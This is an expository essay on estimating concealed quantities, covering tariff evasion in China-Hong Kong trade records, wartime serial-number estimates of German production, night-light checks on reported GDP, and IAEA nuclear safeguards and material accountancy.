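If continental companies had been supplying British smugglers, their trade should have shrunk after 1784. The Dutch company's tea trade with China grew enormously after 1757 and then declined suddenly in the 1780s, according to *The Dutch East India Company's tea trade with China, 1757-1781*. But Britain and the Dutch Republic were at war from 1780 to 1784, so the loss of the smuggling market can't have been the only cause.

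### Why two honest records disagree

Modern customs offices publish trade figures by product and partner country, so anyone can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. The two figures rarely match, and they can differ for at least four legitimate reasons.

Exporters usually value goods at the port of departure, while importers add freight and insurance. Goods recorded as £100 of exports might therefore appear as £106 of imports. This can hide some smuggling, because it makes imports look larger relative to exports, while smuggling makes them look smaller. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January counts as an export in one year and an import in the next. Customs officers at each end may also record the same article under different product codes. This discrepancy disappears in the total for all products, but in the figures for a single product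 it looks like missing goods.

Re-exports are the largest source of distortion in statistics on traded goods, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). Under the United Nations' *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019), customs offices should record imports by country of origin but exports by last known destination. Suppose an American machine passes through a Hong Kong warehouse on its way to a Chinese factory. Hong Kong records an export to China, and China records an import from the United States. Both records follow the guidelines, but the machine's whole value is missing from China's imports from Hong Kong. UN Comtrade's *Bilateral asymmetries*, a guide to the United Nations trade database, lists this difference in how countries record their trading partners as the first of three main causes of gaps, along with freight and insurance, and differences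 in what countries count as trade.

One response is to estimate each innocent difference and remove it. Global Financial Integrity, a research and campaign group, adjusts for re-exports through Hong Kong and for freight costs, which it predicts from distance, infrastructure and the type of goods. It treats the remaining difference as false invoicing. This gives a useful total in money, but any error in the corrections carries over into it.

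### Missing imports from Hong Kong

Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei avoided most of these corrections by asking a narrower question. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2003), they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, to see whether the gap was larger for products that China taxed more heavily. They treated Hong Kong's figures as true because exporters reporting in Hong Kong had no Chinese tariff to avoid.

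They used 1998, because China kept the same tariffs throughout that year. After dropping products with missing records, with more than one tax rate, or with hardly any goods originating in Hong Kong, they had 1,663 products. The tax rate, tariff plus value-added tax, ranged from 13% to 104% and averaged 36%. For each product they calculated:

gap = log(Hong Kong's recorded exports) − log(China's recorded imports)

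A positive gap means that China recorded less than Hong Kong did. The average gap was slightly negative, at −0.12, so the average alone gives no sign of missing imports. This is probably because Chinese customs officers sometimes recorded goods from elsewhere that had passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong goods. These re-exports were worth more than five times as much as Hong Kong's own exports to China. Taiwan, for example, did not allow its firms to trade directly with China, so they often named Hong Kong as the destination, and an intermediary might change the labels on the way. Among the half of products with the highest share of Hong Kong's own goods, the average gap was positive, at 0.57.

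Fisman and Wei then fitted a straight line:

gap = α + β × tax rate + error

The constant, α, absorbs any error that is the same on average at every tax rate. If freight adds 6% to every import, every gap shrinks by about 0.06, which changes α but not the slope, β. The same holds for misrecorded re-exports, provided that customs officers are no more likely to misrecord heavily taxed products than lightly taxed ones. Fisman and Wei argue that this condition holds because China charged the same tariff whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so nobody could save tax by misreporting the route.

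Fisman and Wei estimated β at 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74. One extra percentage point of tax goes with a rise of about 3% in the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 4.4%. They call this a 3% increase in evasion, but the amount of missing goods can grow by much more. If Hong Kong records 100 and China records 90, then 10 are missing. A 3% rise in the ratio lowers China's figure to about 87.4, which increases the missing amount by about a quarter.

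The effect was small and statistically uncertain at tax rates below 34%, strongest between 34% and 42%, and weaker above that. One would expect this if smuggling carries a fixed cost or risk that isn't worth bearing to avoid a small tax.

Tax rates accounted for only 2% of the variation in the gaps. A product one standard deviation from the average had a ratio nearly eight times the average product's, or just over an eighth of it. The gaps are far too noisy to justify accusing any one importer, but the pattern is still visible across 1,663 products. The method also cannot estimate total evasion, because smuggling that is equally common at every tax rate is included in α along with innocent errors.

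Tariff exemptions offer a good test of whether the pattern is evasion. An importer with an exemption has no tariff to evade, so for exempt imports the gap should not rise with the official rate. On average, 80% of a product's imports were exempt. For products whose imports were all exempt, the estimated effect of tax on the gap nearly disappeared. Freight costs or shipping delays would not easily explain that result.

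### The same goods under another name

Goods can go missing from one line of the customs statistics because importers have declared them under another. In 1998 China's tariff was 35% on an ordinary knee-type milling machine and 26.7% on a numerically controlled one. An importer who declared an ordinary machine as numerically controlled avoided 8.3 percentage points of tariff, and an inspector would have needed some knowledge of milling machines to notice.

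Fisman and Wei tested for mislabelling by adding the average tax on similar products to their equation. If importers mislabel goods, a product's gap should be larger when similar products are taxed less. Holding the product's own tax constant, they found that the gap was about 3% larger for each percentage point lower the average tax on similar products was. The estimated effect of the product's own tax also roughly doubled, to 6.07.

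The gaps in physical quantities are also evidence of mislabelling. On its own, a product's tax rate had no clear effect on the quantity gap. Once Fisman and Wei included the tax on similar products, the two effects were large and almost exactly opposite, at 8.37 for a product's own tax and −7.93 for the tax on similar products. Most of the missing goods had apparently passed through customs under the wrong name, though there was also some evidence that importers understated prices. Mislabelling a shipment widens the gap for the higher-taxed category and narrows it for the lower-taxed one, so adding up only the positive gaps would overstate what China failed to record.

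Furniture is a small before-and-after case. In 1996, the highest and lowest tax rates within a narrow furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in reported trade was 64% larger for the highest-taxed products than for the lowest-taxed. After China introduced a uniform rate in 1997, that 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

The result was weaker when Fisman and Wei compared all products between 1997 and 1998, after China had cut rates by an average of 5.6 points. Each one-point change in the tax rate went with a 1.7% change in the gap, which was only just distinguishable from zero. Tariffs had changed in October 1997, so they had to guess the effective rate for that year, and importers who expected the cut could have delayed their shipments.

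A later study casts doubt on the assumption about re-exports. In *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found that traders sent a larger share of a product through Hong Kong, instead of directly, when the Chinese tariff on it was higher, although the route offered no legal tax advantage. They attribute this to evasion being easier there. If so, misrecorded re-exports were probably most common among heavily taxed goods. That would have inflated China's import figures for the same goods whose figures evasion was reducing most, so the true slope would be steeper than 3%.

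## Tank serial numbers and night lights as measures of output

Fisman and Wei could look for missing imports because Hong Kong had recorded the same goods. Usually no second party records what a country's own factories make, so an outsider who cannot see or does not believe the official figures needs a physical trace of the output. In the Second World War, Allied analysts used the serial numbers on captured German equipment to estimate production. Economists now check national income figures against the light that satellites record at night.

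### Why German factories numbered their parts

Early in World War II, the Allies estimated German arms production from prewar figures or from the equipment that German units were supposed to have. Secret sources and prisoners supplied many reports about individual plants, but these contradicted each other so badly that an analyst could find support for any output figure. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the alternative that the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began to develop in early 1943.

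German manufacturers marked almost every part with some combination of maker, date and serial number. The marks let them trace faulty parts to their source and helped the army order the right spares, and both tasks would have been harder without them. The numbers were still on the equipment when it reached the front. British experts had already copied the markings on about 2,000 tyres taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and supply dumps in North Africa. The first tank sample contained about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured paperwork such as log books and repair-depot records.

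To estimate a production rate from serial numbers, an analyst also needs to know when the items were made. Tyres carried a two-letter code for the month and year, which let dealers check a tyre's age without revealing it to customers. Because the serial numbers rose over time, analysts could put a company's tyres in order and read off the sequence of month letters. Dunlop's twelve letters spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards. Continental, the largest maker, used a scrambled version of "Braunschweig", which took longer to solve. Once the analysts had dated the tyres, they calculated monthly output from the rise in serial numbers between one month and the next, using a sample of about 0.3% of the tyres.

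### Estimating a total from the highest serial number

If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to *N* and the enemy captures *k* of them at random, *N* is at least *m*, the highest serial number captured, and probably larger.

The gaps between the captured numbers indicate how much larger. Below *m* there are *m* − *k* numbers that nobody captured, spread over *k* gaps (counting the one below the lowest serial), so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. If the captures are random, the gap above *m* should be as long, on average, as the others. Adding it to *m* gives the estimate:

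N = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

With serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 missing numbers, an average of 14. Adding this average to the highest serial number gives an estimate of 60 + 14 = 74. The formula gives the same answer, 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74.

The estimate is right on average over many random samples, because the expected highest serial is *k*(N + 1)/(*k* + 1), and putting that into the formula gives N. A single estimate from four serials is still rough. If the factory had made 125 tanks, there would be about a 5% chance that four randomly captured tanks would all have serials of 60 or below. The typical error is roughly N/*k*, so collecting five times as many serials cuts it to about a fifth. For an ordinary average, five times the data would cut the error by only a little more than half.

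Ruggles and Brodie do not print the formula, but one of their estimates fits it closely. The Mark V tank, or Panther, had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with its mould number. One company had made about 20 of the tyres on a Panther captured in Sicily, and the highest mould number among them was 77. Ruggles and Brodie estimated that the company had about 80 moulds, and the formula gives 79.85. They gave a probability of 13 in 14 that their estimate was less than 10% too low. The remaining 1 in 14 is roughly the chance that, if the company had 88 moulds, 20 random tyres would all come from the first 77, which is (77/88)^20.

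British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for replacement wheels, the analysts calculated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records later showed the figure was 276. Some of the accuracy must have been luck, because there were so many steps between a mould number and a tank. However, a second calculation, based on the ratio of moulds to tanks for other models, gave a similar result. British and American troops had met only one Panther at the time, but because of the estimate they knew before D-Day to expect many more.

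The formula also requires the first serial number, which was not always 1. Mark II chassis numbers began at 20,000. The statistician Leo Goodman later covered both known and unknown starting numbers, and illustrated his methods with 31 serial numbers from furniture in his department at the University of Chicago, according to *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis*, a set of notes on his paper. When the start is unknown, an analyst can take the distance between the lowest and highest serials and add an average gap at each end. For the four serials above, that gives about 67 tanks instead of 74.

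### The estimates and the German records

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates with the files of the Speer Ministry, which had run German arms production.

| | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks a month, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Tanks a month, June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| Tyres a month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000–1,200,000 | 186,100 |
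| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | about 200,000 | 79,800 |

The serial numbers gave an estimate of 327 tanks built in August 1942, and German files recorded 342. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was nearly 40% too high, but the accepted intelligence estimate was eight times the true figure. The comparisons for tyres and trucks are less exact because the German tyre figure is an average for all of 1943 and the truck figure may include only trucks for the army.

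The older estimates were all too high. Allied agencies had believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in total, and the first serial-number report put the figure at no more than 14,000. Ruggles and Brodie blame the quick victories in Poland and France, which German propaganda had turned into a myth of invincibility. The myth made high figures seem reasonable to analysts who were choosing among reports.

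### Gaps, codes and biased samples

Tank chassis numbers had gaps. A central authority gave each manufacturer bands of numbers, and a new model always started in a new block of a hundred. The last block of the old model was therefore often only partly used, so an analyst who assumed every number belonged to a tank would have counted too many tanks.

The analysts found the gaps by looking at the last two digits. If factories had filled every block, about a quarter of the captured numbers should have ended in 76 to 100. For the Mark II, only 10% did, while 42% ended in 00 to 25. If the first quarter of each block was always full, factories had used about 60% of the Mark II numbers. For the Mark III, 20% ended in 76 to 100 and 30% in 00 to 25, so on the same assumption factories had used about 83%.

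Gearbox numbers were easier to work with because each type of tank used only one or two unbroken series. After allowing for replacement gearboxes, analysts could update an estimate as well with markings from one recent tank as with a large sample of chassis numbers. By January 1945 they knew how many Panthers Germany had built the previous November.

From 1940 the German authorities replaced the makers' names on tanks with three-letter codes as a security measure. The codes hid only who had built a tank, and they did this poorly because most firms kept their distinctive nameplates and the army's inspectors kept using the same personal stamps. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code in its place. Drawing serial numbers at random from a much longer list would have made the highest number useless as a guide to output, but it would also have made it harder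 to order spare parts by number range.

Samples can mislead even when the numbering is simple. Almost 60% of the first tyres collected were aircraft tyres, which made up only 15% of tyre production, because so many came from planes shot down over England. The analysts noticed and treated aircraft and truck tyres separately. They did worse with assault guns, which German factories mounted on tank chassis. Field teams concentrated on tanks, and one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy", so the analysts had no examples of many types of assault gun. Their estimates of assault gun production were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. A separate count based on the guns themselves gave the right level of production, but nobody adopted it.

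The largest overestimate, for the V-1 flying bomb, came from a change in the conversion rate from components to finished bombs. The V-1's assembly number was too complicated to use with the sample available, so the analysts counted components instead. At first this worked well. They estimated that Germany had built 13,000 bombs by the first launch against England, and the true number was about 12,000. Then the assembly plants ran short of sheet metal while the component makers kept producing. From the serial numbers, the analysts estimated that Germany built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably finished no more than 6,000. They could see that too few bombs were arriving to match their estimate, but they did not learn why until later.

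The first report on the V-2 rocket estimated that Germany had made at least 670, but the actual number was 1,900. Many of the rockets it missed were experimental ones, which Germany had numbered separately and used up in tests. Estimates for the next four periods were all within 17% of the recorded figures, and two matched them exactly, although the analysts had examined at most 25 rockets.

### Night lights as a proxy for national income

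Nobody stamps serial numbers on a whole economy. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is a figure that government statisticians assemble from many incomplete sources, and they can get it badly wrong without lying. Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight when the country revised its estimates, and a similar revision in Ghana added 60%, according to *How much should we trust developing country GDP?*

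*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) proposed light as a second measure, because people need it for almost everything they do or buy in the evening. Since the 1970s, United States Air Force weather satellites have carried sensors that were designed to detect clouds by moonlight but also pick up the lights of towns. Each satellite passes over every place on earth between 8:30 and 10 in the evening. Government scientists discard nights with bright moonlight, late sunsets, northern lights or cloud, remove forest fires, and average the remaining data into a yearly map. Each cell of the map covers less than a square kilometre and has a brightness from 0 to 63.

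Brightness is a poor guide to how rich a country is. The average cell in Bangladesh is twice as bright as the average cell in Canada, because most of Canada is empty. Henderson and colleagues therefore studied changes within countries, with this equation:

log(GDP) = ψ × log(light) + country constant + year constant + error

The country constant absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as empty land or heavy use of street lamps. The year constant absorbs anything that affects all countries in the same year. For 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, the slope ψ was 0.277, with a standard error of 0.031. A comparison of only the start and end of the period, 1992–93 and 2005–06, gave a slope of 0.320. A 10% increase in light therefore went with about 3% more GDP. Growth in light accounted for 28% of the variation in long-run GDP growth between countries.

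It would be natural to conclude that light grows three times as fast as income, but Henderson and colleagues estimate that the two grow at about the same rate. Much of the variation in light has nothing to do with income. Some is sensor error, and some reflects what a country produces, since a new steelworks shines more than a software firm of the same value. This noise flattens the slope:

ψ = (1/β) × share of the variation in light growth that comes from income growth

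Here β is the percentage by which light grows when true income grows by 1%. In their preferred figures for low- and middle-income countries, β is 1.15 and the implied share is about 36%, so ψ is about 0.31.

Even a noisy second measure is useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, and errors in official statistics don't affect satellite measurements of light. For the 30 countries with the weakest statistics, Henderson and colleagues combined the two measures, giving the official growth rate a weight of 48% and the rate predicted from light a weight of 52%. Myanmar reported growth of 10.0% a year, while the rate predicted from light was 3.3% and the combined estimate was 6.5%. Burundi reported that its economy was shrinking by 0.7% a year, but the combined estimate was growth of 1.1%. The combined estimate was higher than the official rate in 13 of the 30 countries, so weak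 statistics don't always overstate growth.

The weights depend on the assumption that 90% of the variation in reported growth is real in the countries with better statistics. If the true share is 60%, the weight on official figures for the 30 countries with weak statistics falls from 48% to 26%.

### Saturated sensors and changing satellites

The brightness scale stops at 63, so a city centre that has reached this limit can keep growing without any change in its reading. Only 0.1% of cells worldwide are saturated, meaning that they reach the limit, compared with 1.6% in the Netherlands. Henderson and colleagues left out Bahrain and Singapore, where the share of saturated cells was very high. Accounting for the number of saturated cells barely changed the slope for the remaining countries.

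Night-light readings are harder to compare across years because five satellites supplied them between 1992 and 2008, and each sensor's sensitivity changed as it aged. Operators also adjusted the sensors without recording the settings, possibly to get a better view of clouds. South Korea's average brightness rose by 72% over that period while its GDP rose by 119%, and part of that difference may come from comparing two different satellites.

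The year constant removes any change that brightens or dims every country in the same proportion. It can't correct for a new sensor that is better at detecting faint villages but not bright cities, because such a sensor would raise readings more in poor countries than in rich ones. An experiment in the winters of 1996 and 1997 offers some reassurance. Operators ran one satellite for 18 days on settings that let them measure true brightness, and in lit areas the standard readings rose almost exactly in proportion to it.

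Some of the recorded light comes from flares, which oil producers use to burn off unwanted gas. The areas with flares emitted 31% of sub-Saharan Africa's recorded light in 2000, mostly in Nigeria. Leaving out flaring areas changed the worldwide slope only from 0.277 to 0.284, but in a single oil-producing country the flares could outshine all other sources. Light may also respond slowly to a recession. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, while its light fell by only 6%.

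### How Martinez infers exaggerated growth

Rulers have reasons to want high growth figures, and officials who report bad news to a dictator may suffer for it. After the Soviet census of 1937 gave unwelcome results, the state executed the civil servants in charge of it, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research by the economist Luis Martinez. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night lights to measure how much autocracies exaggerate their growth. He had data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and a yearly index of political freedom from the American organisation Freedom House.

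His argument starts from the assumption that light predicts true growth in the same way under every kind of government:

true growth = ψ × growth in light

Suppose that democracies report this honestly, while autocracies increase it by a proportion *s* before they publish it. For autocracies,

reported growth = (1 + *s*) × ψ × growth in light

A line fitted to reported growth against growth in light will then have a slope of ψ among democracies and a steeper slope, (1 + *s*)ψ, among autocracies. Dividing the second slope by the first cancels ψ and gives 1 + *s*, so there is no need to know any country's true growth.

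Martinez found that the slope was steeper under more authoritarian governments, and his main estimates put *s* at about 0.35. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2% a year would therefore report 2.7%. Over the 21 years his data cover, its economy would grow by 52% in total, but it would report 75%.

The 35% figure is an average across many countries and years, so it does not show that any particular government lied. Officials also cannot be applying it as a rule, because multiplying every growth rate by 1.35 would make a recession look worse.

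A government could in theory fake light as well. Goodhart's law suggests that if lenders began to judge countries by their brightness, some governments would install lights to raise it. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites North Korea, where average brightness fell by 7% between 1992 and 2008, as a sign that this is not common. Electricity use predicts GDP about as well as light does, but electricity figures are available for only 61% of the country-years in Henderson and colleagues' data, and a government that publishes false GDP figures could also publish false electricity figures.

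### Could the slopes differ without lying?

The main objection to Martinez is that, for the same growth in income, light may grow more slowly in autocracies than in democracies even if autocracies report income honestly. This might happen if, say, an autocracy put its new wealth into weapons and daytime factories while a democracy built lit suburbs. A fixed difference in brightness would not explain the result, because the country constants already allow for it.

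Martinez tested many differences of this kind. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), lists economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the capacity of the statistics office, none of which explained the steeper slope. In a 2021 draft, Martinez adds that the result holds under changes in the data sources, the equation and the set of countries.

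Henderson and colleagues' results support him on statistical capacity. Random errors in GDP scatter the points around the line without changing its slope. Among low- and middle-income countries, the researchers found no clear difference in slope between those with weak statistics and those with better ones.

Their results give Martinez less support on wealth. In rich countries the slope appeared to be lower by 0.14, though with a standard error just as large. Many rich countries are democracies, so a technical difference between rich and poor countries could be mistaken for a difference in honesty. Saturation alone is unlikely to be the cause, because it makes growth in light look too small in rich cities, which should make the slope there steeper. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary says that the level of development does not explain Martinez's result, but any such check depends on how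 well the equation describes how lighting changes as countries get richer.

Noise could also produce a steeper slope. In Henderson and colleagues' formula, ψ depends on how much of the variation in light comes from income. If true growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, income accounts for more of the variation in light among autocracies, and the slope is steeper there even if every government reports honestly. With their figures for long-run growth, a spread of true growth rates about 30% wider would raise the slope by 35%. Martinez worked with yearly data, so the exact numbers would differ, but a modest difference in spread might still be enough.

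His best evidence against these explanations is that the gap changes with the motive to lie. In the earlier version, the slope for autocracies was even steeper in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. A government that receives aid because its country is poor has less reason to exaggerate its income until the aid ends. An innocent difference in lighting could explain these results only if it appeared at the same times. Fisman and Wei's tariff exemptions provide similar evidence, since the pattern faded when there was no tariff to evade.

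The elections are the hardest of the three to explain without false reporting. Countries usually lose aid because they have grown richer, and their lighting may be changing at the same time. Lights may also track output differently in years of low growth, since Indonesia's lights dimmed little during its crisis.

Even if the whole gap comes from lying, the 35% measures how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies. If democracies inflated their growth by a hypothetical 5%, autocracies would be inflating theirs by about 42%. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) compared official growth with night lights and found that democracies over-report too. An overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

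The same study's results held when each country could have its own relation between light and GDP. This addresses the objection that countries differ in how they use lighting, but it also means the method can detect only changes in how much a government exaggerates. If a government overstated GDP by the same proportion every year, the exaggeration would become part of the country's normal relation between light and GDP, and the government would look honest.

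## Nuclear material and bombers: counting units that are not equal

Economists had to estimate from data how much income a given amount of light represented, but arms-control officials often agree on a conversion rate instead. They decide in advance how much plutonium to count as enough for one bomb, or how many warheads to count for each bomber, and apply that rate to everything they count. Some of these rates are wrong in ways the officials knew about when they agreed to them.

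### Significant quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not taking material from them for weapons. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Lyman 2014) describes the aim as detecting the removal of a bomb's worth of material in time to stop anyone from making a weapon with it.

To plan inspections, the IAEA needs a figure for how much nuclear material could make one bomb. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested the necessary plants.

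| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

An IAEA advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The figures of 25 kg and 75 kg appeared in the agency's first glossary in 1980 and still apply.

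### Why a kilogram counts differently by enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (U-238). Neutrons of any speed can split U-235, but only fast ones can split U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235.

The critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, grows quickly as U-238 dilutes the U-235. With a 5 cm beryllium shell to reflect escaping neutrons, the critical mass is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and about 400 kg at 20%, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy. The amount of U-235 needed therefore rises from about 25 kg at 90% enrichment to about 80 kg at 20%.

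The IAEA has another unit, the effective kilogram, that follows critical mass more closely. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. The critical mass is then 23 effective kilograms at 90% enrichment (28 × 0.9²) and 16 at 20%, although the critical mass at 20% weighs fourteen times as much.

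The two units can give very different figures for the same stock. In 2012 Iran had about 100 kg of uranium enriched to 20%. This contained 20 kg of U-235, or 80% of the significant quantity, which is 25 kg of U-235. Arms Control Wonk counted the same stock as 4 effective kilograms, which looks well below the significant quantity only because the units differ. Effective kilograms better indicate whether Iran could have built a bomb from the material as it stood. If Iran could enrich it further, the weight of U-235 is more informative, because nearly all the U-235 would end up in the final product.

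### Separative work

Enrichment plants split uranium into a product with more U-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Separative work measures the effort this takes:

separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the weights of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and x is the share of U-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as a stream becomes purer in either isotope. The result is in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year.

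Suppose a government wants one significant quantity of U-235 in weapons-grade uranium, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. If its tails contain 0.3% U-235, the formula gives these results for different starting materials:

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed (kg) | Work already done | Work remaining (SWU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 | 0% | 5,360 |
| 4% (typical reactor fuel) | 673 | 66% | 1,810 |
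| 20% | 126 | 90% | 510 |
| 60% | 42 | 98% | 130 |

The choice of tails matters little here. With tails of 0.2%, the share of the work already done at 4% is 68%.

Reactor fuel at 4% is two-thirds of the way to 90% because most of the effort goes into removing U-238, and most of the U-238 is removed early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. If no U-235 were lost, reaching 4% would mean removing 825 atoms of U-238 and leaving 168. Reaching 20% would mean removing another 140, and going from 20% to 90% would mean removing only 27 more.

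By this measure, the IAEA's rate for low-enriched uranium looks generous. A significant quantity at 4% enrichment is 1,875 kg of uranium (75 ÷ 0.04), but 673 kg is enough to make a significant quantity at 90%. A government with an enrichment plant could therefore make a bomb's worth from about a third of the amount that the agency treats as significant. One defence of the higher figure is that inspectors have longer to notice the loss, because the glossary allows 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium instead of days. They may also notice the enrichment plant.

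The rate also jumps at 20% enrichment. A significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20% but 377 kg at 19.9%, although the two materials are almost identical. Britain's window tax jumped in a similar way at a house's tenth window. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) responds to a recent article in which Lyman examined the weapons potential of uranium enriched to just below 20%.

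### Material accountancy

Inspectors who know what counts as a bomb's worth still have to find out whether any is missing. Operators of nuclear plants keep accounts for each part of the plant, and the IAEA checks them. From time to time the operator stops to measure everything on hand and works out the difference from the books:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

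Noejovich used nearly the same calculation to estimate how much mercury Peru's refiners had consumed. The result should be large for the refiners but close to zero for a nuclear plant.

Where material comes in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount on record minus the amount found should be exactly zero, and any other result means a mistake or a theft. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because weighing and sampling have errors and some material stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators often have to estimate it. The result can even be negative, which means the plant found more plutonium than its records show.

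The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The standard deviation is 0.3% for a plant making uranium fuel, 1% for one that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 25% for a waste store.

Suppose a separation plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The normal measurement error of one per cent is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 20 kg is missing from the year's accounts, that is enough for two bombs but only a quarter of the normal error, so the operator could honestly call it a measuring problem.

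Even with a statistical test, the accounts are unlikely to reveal the removal of enough material for one bomb. Suppose inspectors set their threshold so that honest errors alone would trigger an investigation 1% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold is about 186 kg of missing material. Someone who removes 8 kg over the year, enough for one bomb, raises the chance of an investigation from 1% to about 1.3%. That chance would reach 50% only if they removed about 186 kg, enough for 23 bombs.

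Large plants are difficult because the error grows with the amount of plutonium handled, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. In a plant handling 100 kg a year, a 1% error is 1 kg, and a missing 8 kg would be obvious. Uranium fuel plants are easier too. One handling 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment processes 40 tonnes of U-235, so a 0.3% error is 120 kg, or 1.6 significant quantities.

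More frequent accounting helps somewhat. If the separation plant balanced its accounts every month, each month's error would be about 6.7 kg, leaving aside errors in measuring the stock inside the plant. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error over the year would fall from 80 kg to about 23 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. But a scale that reads 1% too high in January probably reads 1% too high in February. Repeating the measurement doesn't reduce this kind of error, so the actual yearly error lies between 23 and 80 kg.

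A government that wanted to steal plutonium from its own plant could exploit the error in several ways. It could keep honest records, take a few kilograms and let the loss appear as material unaccounted for. It could leave the stolen plutonium on the books and hope that inspectors did not measure the containers it had emptied. Or it could record the missing plutonium as waste, which is measured least accurately. If the books show 100 kg of plutonium in a waste store, a 25% error is 25 kg, enough for three bombs.

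### Seals, cameras and inspections

Seals and cameras avoid part of the problem because their reliability doesn't depend on how much plutonium is in the building. Inspectors measure a container's contents once and seal it. If the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again. Some seals are wire loops with an identifying number, and others are fibre-optic loops connected to a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing.

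Cameras keep watch between inspectors' visits, and radiation detectors at doorways can register nuclear material carried through. At reactors that refuel while running, detectors near the core count the used fuel bundles as they come out. Other instruments track a reactor's power, which can show whether the operator has been irradiating extra uranium to make undeclared plutonium.

None of these devices proves a theft. A broken seal may be an accident, so inspectors have to measure the material again, with the same errors that affect accounting. They also cannot seal a solution that is moving through a working plant. The IAEA therefore treats accounting as the basic measure and seals and cameras as additions to it.

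Inspectors also have to guard against substitution. The ways to conceal a theft listed in the glossary include using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. Inspectors don't measure every item, so they choose a random sample large enough to have a good chance of including a tampered item.

All of this applies to plants that a government has declared. After inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some countries in the 1990s, the IAEA sought wider powers to look for them. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. They can also wipe surfaces or take samples of soil, water and vegetation, in which a laboratory can detect traces of materials the government has not declared.

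### Are the significant quantities too large?

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and designs have improved since 1945. Cochran and Paine wrote *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group. They called the IAEA's figures outdated and asked for an eightfold cut, which would reduce the figure for plutonium to 1 kg. The United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about who might be making the bomb.

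The agency's definition provides a partial answer. A significant quantity includes the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, so it should be larger than the amount in the finished weapon. It is also a planning figure for inspections, and Moore objects to people describing it as the minimum for a bomb. These points explain why the figure might be somewhat higher than a weapon's contents, but they do not show that 8 kg is the right amount, and a government that could make a bomb from 4 kg would not need to take 8.

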